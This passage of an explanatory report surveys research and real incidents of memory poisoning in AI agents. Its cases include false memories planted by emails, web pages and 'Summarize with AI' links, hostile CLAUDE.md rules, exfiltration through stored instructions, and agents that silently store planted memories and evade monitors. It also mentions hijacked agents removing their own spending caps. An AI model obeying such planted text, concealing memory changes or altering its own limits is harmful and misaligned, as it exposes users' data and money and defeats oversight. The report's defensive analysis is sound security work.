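Yang and colleagues distinguish two ways for hostile text to reach a later task: persistence, where the memory system retrieves the original entry again, and propagation, where it retrieves a newer entry that carries the same content. For example, a banking agent might read a false rule in session 1 and follow it in session 3 by sending $10 to the attacker. The record of session 3 includes that payment and perhaps the agent's reason for it, so updating the memory with that record may create a second entry. By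 session 5, the memory may contain both the original rule and an apparent precedent for following it.

With A-MEM, 60.3 percent of the tasks that retrieved hostile text retrieved only the original entry, 8.0 percent retrieved only newer entries, and 31.7 percent retrieved both. If only the original had been deleted at the end of the run, nearly 40 percent of these tasks would still have retrieved hostile text. Deleting it earlier would work better because the agent would have had less time to write new entries. With Graphiti, about 18 percent of the tasks that retrieved hostile text retrieved newer entries.

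The researchers left retrieved memories out of the session record used for each memory update, so a memory system couldn't multiply an entry just by copying what it had retrieved. The text had to appear in something the agent did, read or wrote during the session. A product without this precaution might spread hostile entries faster.

### After about fifty ordinary sessions

An agent that someone has used for months has a fuller memory than one in a short experiment. To imitate long use, the researchers took 31 runs that mixed all four kinds of task and first loaded each memory system with recorded conversations, on average 48 sessions and about 500 messages. They did each run once for each of four attack goals, for a total of 124 runs per system.

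| Memory system | Mixed runs affected at least once, empty memory | Mixed runs affected at least once, after about 50 ordinary sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Memora | 60.5% | 45.2% |
| A-MEM | 46.8% | 31.5% |
| Letta | 37.9% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 32.3% | 21.8% |
| Graphiti | 25.0% | 12.9% |

The ordinary conversations competed with the hostile text for retrieval, which weakened the attack on every system. Memora was still affected in 56 of the 124 runs. The agent acted on the text in only 5.3 percent of Memora's later tasks, but runs averaged about 21 of these tasks, so the attack often succeeded at least once.

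Letta's fall to zero probably comes from its core memory, a short section that the model receives in every session. When the memory was empty, hostile text could get into this section and stay. In the mixed runs without earlier conversations, that text affected about 15 percent of Letta's tasks both soon after the attack and more than 30 sessions later, while its effect declined in the other four systems. After 50 ordinary sessions, the core memory apparently held more relevant text instead.

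Letta still stored the hostile text in 96 percent of runs, but it retrieved the text in only 7.9 percent of later tasks, and the agent never acted on it. Zero in 124 runs is consistent with a true rate as high as about 2.4 percent, or about 9 percent if only the 31 different task sequences count as independent. Someone who starts using a new agent and soon lets it read hostile email faces more risk than these results suggest.

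### Hidden in Memory: false memories about the user

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) examined attacks that make an assistant store a false statement about its user. For example, a marketing page might cause it to remember that the user prefers a certain brand of drink. The researchers paired 700 documents with false memories, of which 500 concerned the assistant's conversation, such as the user's tastes, beliefs or health, and 200 concerned actions, such as how an agent should handle files. The user asked an ordinary question about the document and did not ask the assistant to remember anything.

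The experiments tested two designs. In one, the assistant decides when to call a tool that saves a memory. In the other, a separate model called a memory manager reads the conversation afterwards and decides what to keep.

| Model | False memories about conversation, saved by the assistant | False memories about actions, saved by the assistant | About conversation, saved by a manager | About actions, saved by a manager |
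|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 75.0% | 46.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 80.4% | 61.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 86.4% | 82.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 78.8% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 54.2% | 59.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 13.6% | 5.5% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely stored false memories about actions, but it stored most of those about conversation when it controlled the memory tool. It was also the model most likely to warn the user. When it stored nothing, it often said the document contained an instruction it would not follow. The GPT models usually answered the question without mentioning the attempt, so a user would not have learned that the document was hostile.

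The 99.8 percent rate is for a strong attack in one set-up, and the results depend heavily on the hostile text and the software around the model. An earlier attack that the researchers used for comparison succeeded on GPT-5.5 in only 4.2 percent of the conversation tests with the memory tool. GPT-5.5 also stored fewer false memories when the researchers ran it with the prompts and document formats of Claude or Gemini.

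The memory manager received only the user's question and the assistant's answer, not the document, so the hostile content had to appear in the answer before the manager could save it. This extra step usually lowered the rate, which also depended on the manager. In a smaller comparison of five managers, Claude Haiku 4.5 saved the false memory in 24.3 percent of cases and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in 63.8 percent. The table's results come from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, so a company using a stricter memory manager could expect lower rates.

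### From a stored memory to a changed answer

A stored memory does no harm until a later session retrieves it. Pulipaka and colleagues started new conversations without the original document, and half of their requests related to the false memory. A model that selected relevant memories retrieved the false one for at least 90 percent of the related requests and 3 to 18 percent of the unrelated ones.

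For GPT-5.5 and related requests about conversation, the three steps combine as follows:

1.000 stored × 0.950 retrieved × 0.611 used = 0.58

The attack therefore worked from start to finish in 58 percent of cases. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate was 52 percent (0.720 × 0.875 × 0.825). Sonnet stored fewer false memories but was more likely to use the ones it had, which cancelled most of its advantage.

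For actions, the end-to-end rate was 65 percent for GPT-5.5 and 3 percent for Sonnet. Sonnet's rate was low only because it usually refused to store the false memories. It stored three in those 100 tests, and all three later affected what the agent did. Across the five models with end-to-end results, the rates for related requests ranged from 41 to 74 percent for conversation and from 3 to 66 percent for actions. For unrelated requests, the rates were at most 1 percent for conversation and 5 percent for actions.

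That protection for unrelated requests depends on how the system retrieves memories. Many systems return a fixed number of entries closest in meaning to the request, even if none is close. This kind of search retrieved false memories about actions almost every time, whether or not the request was related. It raised the estimated end-to-end rate for unrelated requests to Gemini 3.1 Pro from 5 percent to 27.5 percent.

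The researchers also tried adding warnings to the assistant's own instructions. A simple warning not to save memories from outside documents barely helped GPT-5.5, which still stored 94.6 percent of the false memories about conversation. A more carefully developed warning cut this to 1.2 percent without stopping the assistant from saving what users asked it to. When they adapted the attack to that warning, the rate rose to 15.2 percent for GPT-5.5 and from 6.2 to 64.6 percent for Kimi K2.6.

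### Bad Memory: hostile rules in Claude Code and Codex

Coding agents often keep their memory in ordinary text files in the user's project. Anthropic's Claude Code automatically loads a file called CLAUDE.md at the start of each session, and OpenAI's Codex loads one called AGENTS.md. These files can point the agent to other files, such as a list of the user's preferred tools. In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) tested both agents in the workspace of a fictional software engineer.

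In early trials, the researchers tried to make the agents change their own memory files by giving them hostile outside content. This didn't succeed easily, even though the agents had instructions in their workspace to save anything useful without asking permission. The researchers don't report how many attempts they made.

The main experiment began with a hostile rule already in the agent's memory file. A rule could get there if a user copied instructions from a public website, as many developers do. One rule was to add code that would print the user's private login key. Another was to install a version of a software package with known security flaws, and a third was to recommend a particular credit card. The user then asked for ordinary help with programming or spending.

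| Model | Exposed the key | Installed the flawed package | Recommended the card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80% | 100% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30% | 0% | 40% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 80% | 100% |

The two stronger models, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, never exposed the key but usually installed the package, which looks like a normal step in a programming project. The card attack worked every time on one of them and never on the other. Each figure comes from only ten trials, so the true rate could be as high as about 26 percent even where the result was zero. GPT-5.2 accepted the instruction to install the package but never ran the installation, so its zero there doesn't show caution.

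A model can refuse to follow a hostile rule and still leave it in memory. In a longer test with three sessions, Opus 4.7 refused to expose the key every time but left the rule in the file in all ten trials. For the credit card, it typically warned the user and offered to delete the rule. A user who missed the warning and later switched to a cheaper model would still have the rule. GPT-5.2 removed the rule about the key in every trial and sometimes wrote a new one against such requests. But it also moved the instruction about the flawed package into AGENTS.md, where every later session would load it.

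Haiku 4.5 exposed the key in 60 percent of first sessions and in all later ones. In the first session, the model left a program containing the hostile code in the project. It later used that program as an example to follow, which seems to explain the increase. The hostile code had spread outside the memory files, so cleaning those files would not have been enough.

Planted rules don't always have such clear effects. Santos de Moura and Güler (2026), in *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files*, gave coding agents memory files that encouraged them to leave out security checks, then had them complete 36 programming tasks. The change in the share of secure solutions ranged from −8 to +6 percentage points, with no consistent pattern. Agents may find general encouragement to write less secure code harder to apply than an order to install a named package. Claude Code mentioned the file in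 about two-thirds of its final messages to the user, but even agents that identified the file as an attack sometimes wrote vulnerable code.

### Why outside text succeeded in one study and not the other

In one study, GPT-5.5 stored 99.8 percent of the false memories about conversation. The other study also included GPT-5.5, but outside content rarely got into memory, so the model alone can't explain the difference.

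The kind of memory probably matters most. Pulipaka and colleagues gave their assistants a tool for saving facts about the user, and saving a new preference is an intended use of that tool. Gadgil and colleagues tried to get agents to change files of working instructions in a coding project, and they suspect that the agents treat these files as more privileged.

The studies also differed in effort. Pulipaka and colleagues refined their attack and measured it on 700 documents. Gadgil and colleagues made preliminary attempts and reported no success rate, so their results don't show what a determined attacker could achieve against Claude Code or Codex.

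The two studies' results are much closer on what happens once hostile content is in memory. Both found that models often use it when it fits the task and looks like a normal preference or requirement. But tests that start with planted rules measure only how often the agent follows them, not how often an attacker can get them into memory. Suppose outside text gets into a coding agent's memory in 2 percent of attempts (an invented figure) and the agent then follows it 80 percent of the time. The whole attack would work in only 1.6 percent of attempts. If the user copies the hostile rules into the file, the 2 percent no longer applies, and the attack would work 80 percent of the time.

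### How freely an agent writes

The benchmark MPBench compares two agents that run on the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, but manage memory differently. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, created it to test OpenClaw, the agent that someone added to Cline's package, and Hermes, another open-source agent. They first identified four ways for text to enter memory:

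- Someone explicitly tells the agent to remember something.
- The agent's standing instructions tell it to save anything that seems important.
- The software summarizes a long conversation to free up space and saves the summary.
- The agent turns a completed task into a reusable procedure.

Only the first way of saving a memory needs an explicit command. In the other three, the agent judges what matters, so it can save a false statement that looks useful. The fourth way, storing a procedure, is especially risky because the agent follows the procedure step by step. The researchers tested it only on Hermes because OpenClaw doesn't save memories this way.

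In 3,240 test cases, Hermes stored the hostile content 66.7 percent of the time and acted on 64.7 percent of what it had stored. OpenClaw stored 34.3 percent and acted on 17.4 percent of that. Multiplying the two rates for each agent gives an end-to-end rate of about 43 percent for Hermes and 6 percent for OpenClaw. Both used the same model, so the sevenfold difference comes from the agent software.

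Hermes has broader rules than OpenClaw about what to save, and it summarizes its memory sooner. The gap between them was widest for false statements presented as ordinary facts, without any instruction to remember them. Hermes stored 64.5 percent of these and OpenClaw 8.3 percent. Hermes also loads its saved memory at the start of every session, while OpenClaw reads its memory only when the model calls a search tool. These features help Hermes remember more for its user, but they also give an attacker more opportunities.

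Tools for detecting prompt injections helped only partly. The best of the four tested caught 67.7 percent of the attacks and wrongly flagged 1 percent of harmless texts. It caught 84.4 percent of attacks with recognizable signs, such as a command to remember something, but only 42.5 percent of those that looked like normal information. Retraining the detectors on memory attacks improved them only slightly. A false statement about company policy may contain nothing suspicious, and a detector can't identify it as false without access to the real policy.

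In many of the tests, the agent received the hostile text in a block already labelled as outside data instead of fetching it with a tool. The results also come from one model, so the comparison between the two agents is more reliable than either agent's exact rate.

### What a check before writing can miss

A memory system can also examine each new entry before saving it. Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *MemPoison*, tested this kind of filter with 1,227 cases on ten models. They divided the attacks into three types. In a single-record attack, one entry is harmful alone, such as a false address for a company's server. In a multi-record attack, several entries look harmless separately but mislead the agent when it reads them together. One entry might say the company has two servers, another that the newer one is faster, and a third might give the newer server's address. In a dormant attack,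 an entry has no effect until a particular task comes up, such as the monthly financial report.

The filter checked whether a new entry was consistent with what the system already knew.

| Type of attack | Attacks that succeeded without a filter | Attacks that succeeded with the filter | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-record | 45.4% | 4.8% | 89% |
| Multi-record | 51.7% | 22.5% | 56% |
| Dormant | 76.7% | 27.8% | 64% |
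| All | 62.6% | 20.1% | 68% |

The filter worked best on single-record attacks because the harm is already visible in the entry when the filter checks it. In a multi-record attack, no single entry contains much that looks harmful. To catch a dormant attack, the filter would have to predict the later task that makes the entry harmful. If it rejected every entry that might cause harm in some combination or at some future time, it would also reject much of what users want the agent to remember. As tested, the filter reduced the models' accuracy on tasks without hostile memories only slightly, from 94.4 to 93.7 percent.

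Checks at other stages fill some of these gaps. A method that favoured entries from reliable sources during retrieval reduced the success rate of multi-record attacks from 51.7 to 17.0 percent, because the agent received all the pieces together less often. It did almost nothing against single-record attacks, which still succeeded 43.7 percent of the time. When Gao and colleagues combined this method with the filter and a check for unusual entries, the overall attack success rate fell to 10.7 percent.

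That still leaves roughly one attack in ten. If the expense summary in *MemHarmBench* led to a payment to Harbor Clearing, a list of approved recipients could still block it months after the agent had saved the rule. But the summary would remain wrong until someone corrected the memory.

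## Poisoned memory and trust settings in products people use

Outside the lab, the best-documented attempts to plant false memories come from ordinary businesses seeking customers. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that 31 companies in 14 industries had tried to make AI assistants remember them as trusted or preferred sources. Its security researchers found about 50 different such prompts in 60 days by examining links to AI assistants in email traffic.

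### Advertising through an assistant's memory

The companies put the prompts behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites and behind similar links. Clicking one opens the visitor's assistant with a request already filled in. The request is for a summary of the page, but it also includes an instruction to remember the company, for example as an authority on personal finance. The most aggressive prompts contained a whole product advertisement for the assistant to remember. Several promoted health or financial sites, and one came from a security company.

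An assistant may be more likely to follow such a request than instructions in a hostile email, because the text arrives where the user's own words normally would. Training a model to ignore instructions in web pages should offer little protection here, and CaMeL's planning model would treat the text as the user's request. As in reflected cross-site scripting, the attack affects only people who open the link, but a saved memory can keep affecting them long after they close the page.

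Microsoft counted attempts but did not report how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the memory, or whether any recommendation changed as a result. Its example of a finance chief who commits millions to a cloud provider because of a planted memory is invented. Microsoft also found that the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that some behaviour reported earlier in its own Copilot no longer occurred. Laboratory results can't supply the missing figures, because success rates varied widely with the agent and the attacker's aim.

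More than 31 companies are probably involved, because Microsoft looked only at links in email. Microsoft also found free tools, marketed as a way to "build presence in AI memory," that add these buttons to a website.

A slanted recommendation for invoicing software does little harm. Microsoft is more concerned that many of these sites also have comment sections and forums. An assistant that has stored a site as authoritative may give more weight to anything on it, including a hostile comment from a stranger. The company promoting the site would then have made a later attack easier.

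### False memories in ChatGPT

Security researchers had demonstrated the underlying weakness almost two years earlier. OpenAI introduced memory in ChatGPT in February 2024, and by May Johann Rehberger had found several ways for outside text to change it. *ChatGPT*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, describes how a document in a connected Google Drive or an uploaded image could make the assistant save false memories. An injection could add dozens at once or delete all the real ones. Web pages worked less reliably, apparently because OpenAI had added some protection there.

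OpenAI closed the report as a model safety issue, not a security vulnerability. In June Rehberger sent a second demonstration that was harder to classify that way. A website planted a memory that made ChatGPT's Mac app send an attacker everything the user typed, and every reply, in all later chats. The app sent the data in the address of an image, a method later used in EchoLeak. According to Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, OpenAI had partly closed this route in the web version in December 2023, but the Mac app still had the flaw. Because the planted memory persisted, a single visit to a hostile page could expose every conversation that followed instead of just one.

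OpenAI's September 2024 fix to the Mac app stopped the data from leaving, but websites and documents could still write to memory. That left users exposed to false facts and bad advice, which do harm even if no data reaches the attacker.

OpenAI also had ChatGPT read web pages through a separate model that had no access to the user's memories. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT* describes how researchers got around this. The separate model could include a page's instructions in its answer, and ChatGPT, which had access to memory, could then follow them. CaMeL avoids this problem because its planning model never reads what the second model returns. The advisory listed no fix when Tenable published it.

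### A travel assistant on Amazon Bedrock

In October 2025, Unit 42 demonstrated a similar attack on an agent it had built with Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service companies use to make agents. The agent could book and cancel trips and read websites. At the end of each session, a model summarized the conversation, and the software added the summary to the agent's instructions in later sessions.

A user gave the agent a link to a hostile page. The injection targeted the summary, not the conversation, so the agent replied normally. When the user returned several days later to book a trip, the agent made the booking correctly but also sent the details to an outside server by opening a web address. The user would have seen nothing unusual in either session.

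The attacker's text gained authority by being stored. It entered the system as web page content and came back as part of the agent's instructions, which models tend to follow more closely. The customer's support ticket at Supabase similarly gained power when it was read by an assistant whose key gave it more access than the customer had.

Unit 42 ran the test with Bedrock's optional protections switched off. Amazon replied that such problems are easy to mitigate by turning on its filter for prompt attacks, and Unit 42 agreed that the built-in protections can stop this particular attack. The demonstration therefore shows what can happen to a poorly protected agent, but it doesn't measure how often this happens to Amazon's customers. Restricting the agent to a list of permitted websites would also have limited the damage, because it used the same web tool to read the hostile page and to send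 the data. Each user had a separate memory, so one poisoned summary affected only one person.

### MemGhost: one email and a silent change

A user who learns of a false memory right away can delete it, so an attacker benefits if the agent doesn't mention the change. In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They trained a program called MemGhost to write a single email that would plant a chosen false memory. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent stored the memory, gave no sign of it in its visible reply, and behaved differently because of it in a new session.

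The researchers used a real mail server and put one hostile email among harmless ones in each of 56 test cases. In some runs, the user asked the agent to check the mail. In others, the agent checked the mail on a schedule, as many personal agents do, and contacted the user only when its instructions required it.

| Model | Stored the memory, scheduled check | Whole attack succeeded, scheduled check | Stored the memory, user's request | Reply gave no sign, user's request | Whole attack succeeded, user's request |
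|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 96.4% | 91.1% | 89.3% | 96.4% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.4% | 87.5% | 94.6% | 82.1% | 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92.9% | 80.4% | 92.9% | 80.4% | 71.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 94.6% | 78.6% | 98.2% | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 96.4% | 75.0% | 96.4% | 51.8% | 42.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.2% | 71.4% | 51.8% | 51.8% | 48.2% |

The Claude models ran in an agent built with Anthropic's Claude Code software, and the others ran in OpenClaw. With GPT-5.4 and scheduled checks, the agent stored the false memory in 54 of the 56 cases, the memory changed its later behaviour in 49, and the agent never told the user.

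MiniMax-M2.5 also stored almost every false memory, but when a user had asked it to check the mail, it often revealed the attack by including its reasoning in the reply. Zhang and colleagues point out that cleaner, shorter replies hide this kind of attack better. Users generally prefer such replies, so the attack may become harder to notice as products improve.

These results came from a sophisticated attack. MemGhost was trained beforehand on a simulated personal agent, although in the test itself it could send only one email and got no feedback. Simple handwritten injections never succeeded from start to finish on GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6. This difference may partly explain why Gadgil and colleagues had so little success getting outside text into the memory files of Claude Code and Codex.

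Attacks succeeded less often when users told the agent to report what it had checked and what actions it had taken. The success rate fell from 75.0 to 1.8 percent on OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, from 71.4 to 19.6 percent for Sonnet 4.5, and from 48.2 to 23.2 percent for Sonnet 4.6. The request mostly exposed the attack rather than preventing it. OpenClaw still stored the false memory in 67.9 percent of cases, so the user had to read the report and remove the entry.

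A model's own report of a memory change is also less dependable than a notice from the software that saves the memory. In 2024 ChatGPT displayed "Memory updated" when its memory changed, and users could click the notice to see what was new. Such a notice doesn't depend on the model reporting the change, but it helps little if nobody is watching while the agent works.

Defences meant to detect the attack did poorly. A detector that checked incoming emails missed about 92 percent of the hostile ones. A monitor that reviewed the agent's full record of actions missed 93 percent of attacks on OpenClaw and 40 percent on the Claude-based agent. The emails made saving the memory look like a normal part of handling email.

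Several features of the test favoured the attacker. The researchers assumed that the email had passed any spam filter, and they started each agent with a fresh workspace. In MemoryDojo, attacks became weaker after about 50 ordinary sessions, but Zhang and colleagues did not measure whether their false memories would fade over weeks of use. The tests predate GPT-6 Astra, the model that runs Dots.

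### Settings that determine whom an agent trusts

A model may ignore a false memory, but some stored settings directly determine what an agent can do. These settings, called trust state, specify whom or what the agent should trust. They include saved approvals, permitted recipients and instruction files that load at every start.

Suppose a company's agent can pay only the suppliers on an approved list. A hostile invoice causes the agent to remember a criminal's account as belonging to a supplier, but the authorization check blocks the payment because the account isn't on the list. Now suppose the agent can also edit the list. The same invoice could make it add the criminal's account, and the check, still working as designed, would then approve this payment and later ones up to the spending limit.

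Researchers have seen hijacked agents remove their own spending caps, and the membership token sent to Grok's wallet reportedly gave it more permissions. An agent should therefore be able to read its spending caps and permissions but not change them. If a person has to approve each new recipient, a waiting period like Bankr's allows time to catch a mistake.

Saved approvals have a similar weakness, because the user gives them before knowing what the agent will read. A Dot allowed to use a website login today can still use it next week, after reading a page the user never considered. Approving each action separately is safer but interrupts the user more often.

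Some agents have no record of whom to trust except their own memory. Akto's *Memory Poisoning in AI Agents* describes a November 2025 test in which the security company Lakera used indirect injection to corrupt an agent's memory, giving the agent lasting false beliefs about its own security policies and its relationships with vendors. A company that keeps such policies in a protected file can compare the agent's version with the original, but if the only copy is in the agent's memory, the agent follows the attacker's version and the company has nothing to check it against.

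### TrapDoor and the files that agents load at every start

In May 2026 criminals began altering agents' instruction files in a real campaign. They published more than 34 malicious packages on npm and on the main registries for the programming languages Python and Rust. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the packages stole passwords, cloud credentials and cryptocurrency wallets from developers. The security company Socket, which calls the campaign TrapDoor, found that several of the npm packages also changed two instruction files, Claude Code's CLAUDE.md and Cursor's .cursorrules.

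The packages ran as ordinary programs with the developer's rights, so they could carry out the first theft without an AI agent. The altered files gave the attackers a way back in. A developer might delete the package and replace every stolen password, then start a coding agent that reads the hostile file and exposes the new passwords. TrapDoor also used older methods to get back in, such as scheduled jobs, so removing only the AI files would not have been enough either.

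The attackers also tried to spread the files by proposing changes to popular open-source AI projects, including LangChain and Browser Use. The changes would add instruction files with hidden instructions for coding agents to run a "security scan" that would find and steal a developer's secrets. Socket suspected that the attackers were testing whether project maintainers would accept such files. If a maintainer accepted one, every developer who downloaded the project could receive the file, which would look like part of the project.

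Socket showed that attackers planted or tried to plant hostile instructions, but not that an agent followed them. In laboratory tests, coding agents obeyed rules planted in such files between 0% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the rule. SOCRadar, a security company, says public reports give no definitive list of victims or total for losses. The same packages contained many other ways of stealing data, so it would be hard to tell which thefts involved an agent.

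Projects can reduce this risk by reviewing instruction files as carefully as program code. A sentence in CLAUDE.md can make an agent run a command, though a reviewer may think of the file as documentation. An agent without access to passwords and cloud credentials would also have little to reveal if it obeyed a malicious instruction.

### LayerX's claim about forged requests

In October 2025, shortly after OpenAI released its Atlas browser, LayerX, which sells browser security, claimed that a hostile web page could also write to ChatGPT's memory through cross-site request forgery. If a logged-in user opened a malicious link, the forged request would make ChatGPT save the attacker's instructions.

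The attacker would not have to fool a model at this stage, because the request would go straight to ChatGPT's servers. If the claim is right, a classic web flaw allowed the write to memory, and request tokens like those that protect a bank's transfer form should prevent it. The later stages would still depend on the model. In LayerX's example, a user asked ChatGPT for help with a program, and it added code that would download something from the attacker's server. ChatGPT displayed a warning, but a user could easily have missed it.

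The attack would also avoid one of the main limits of a forged request, which is that the attacker must prepare every step in advance. A forged request that plants a memory has to succeed only once, and the assistant can then adapt the stored instructions to whatever the user is doing.

LayerX reported the flaw to OpenAI and withheld the technical details, which protected users but left outsiders unable to confirm the claim from what LayerX published. The news coverage adds no independent evidence. iTnews' *Researchers find vulnerabilities in OpenAI's Atlas agentic browser* attributes the finding to LayerX. The AI Incident Database entry repeats The Hacker News' *New ChatGPT Atlas Browser* (2025), which relies on LayerX and includes no reply from OpenAI. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), published in December, addresses a different problem,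 injections against the browser's agent.

LayerX also said Atlas users were up to 90 percent more vulnerable to phishing than Chrome or Edge users, but that figure should be read carefully. In its test, Atlas blocked 5.8 percent of malicious pages and Edge blocked 53 percent, so Atlas blocked about 89 percent fewer. But 94.2 percent of the pages got through Atlas and 47 percent through Edge, so an Atlas user was about twice as likely to reach one. Neither comparison measures how many people had their memory changed.

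### Finding a false entry

Some products make it fairly easy to look for a false memory. Microsoft 365 Copilot lists saved memories in its personalization settings, where a user can delete them one at a time or turn the feature off. OpenClaw keeps memories in text files, but a user has to know where they are on the computer that runs the agent. Other agents use databases that people can't read without special tools. After weeks of use, any of these lists, files or databases may contain too much to check by hand. Users of Dots can't view individual memories.

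A false entry may also look normal. A user who sees that an assistant remembers a certain website as reliable may assume they once said so. Knowing where the entry came from would settle the question, but products don't always show users this. When Rehberger examined ChatGPT in 2024, each memory had a date, but it was not the date the assistant saved it.

Developers can sometimes find out more than users. Amazon's logs can record every input and output of a Bedrock agent's model, and another feature traces how the agent used its memory. An investigator with these records could follow the travel assistant's false memory back to the web page, but the traveller could not. Logs also have to last as long as the memories. Bedrock can keep a memory for up to 365 days, while Microsoft's published searches for suspicious links cover at most 30 days of its security data. A search in March would miss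 a link clicked in January, although the memory might still be there.

Microsoft suggests asking the assistant to explain a suspicious recommendation and provide references. This may expose a planted memory, but the model writing the explanation is also using that memory. ChatGPT offers temporary chats that don't use memory, so a user could ask the same question in a temporary chat and a normal one. A large difference between the answers would be a reason to look through the saved entries, but not proof of a planted memory, because a model can give different answers to the same question.

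Zhang and colleagues recommend labeling each memory with its source and asking the user before saving anything sensitive. A user could then use the labels to delete every memory that came from one email, including those they would not have recognized as false.

### Why a new password does not remove it

A stored memory remains after the user closes the session. Deleting the hostile email doesn't remove it either, because the agent has already saved its own version. Switching computers may not help, since ChatGPT stores memories with the user's account and they appear wherever the user logs in, including on a work computer.

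A new password locks out someone who stole the old one, but it doesn't remove a false memory planted in an agent. The attacker who planted it doesn't need a password, because the agent reads the false entry after its rightful user logs in. At Salesloft, cancelling the stolen tokens ended the thieves' access. Cancelling an agent's tokens would similarly stop it from using the connected services, but the false memory would still be there when the user reconnected them.

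After an attack like TrapDoor, a developer has to clean the computer before replacing the stolen credentials, because an agent that still loads a hostile instruction file could expose the new credentials as soon as the developer creates them. SOCRadar advises checking project folders and home directories for unexpected changes to instruction files.

Deleting the original poisoned entry may leave newer ones with the same content, as in MemoryDojo. A false supplier may also appear in a saved report or spreadsheet that the agent later reads. Someone cleaning up therefore has to check both the agent's memory and what it produced after the attack.

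If nobody can identify all the false entries, the user can restore a copy of the memory from before the attack, provided one exists and someone knows when the attack happened. Otherwise the safest choice is to clear the memory completely, which also deletes everything the user wanted the agent to remember.
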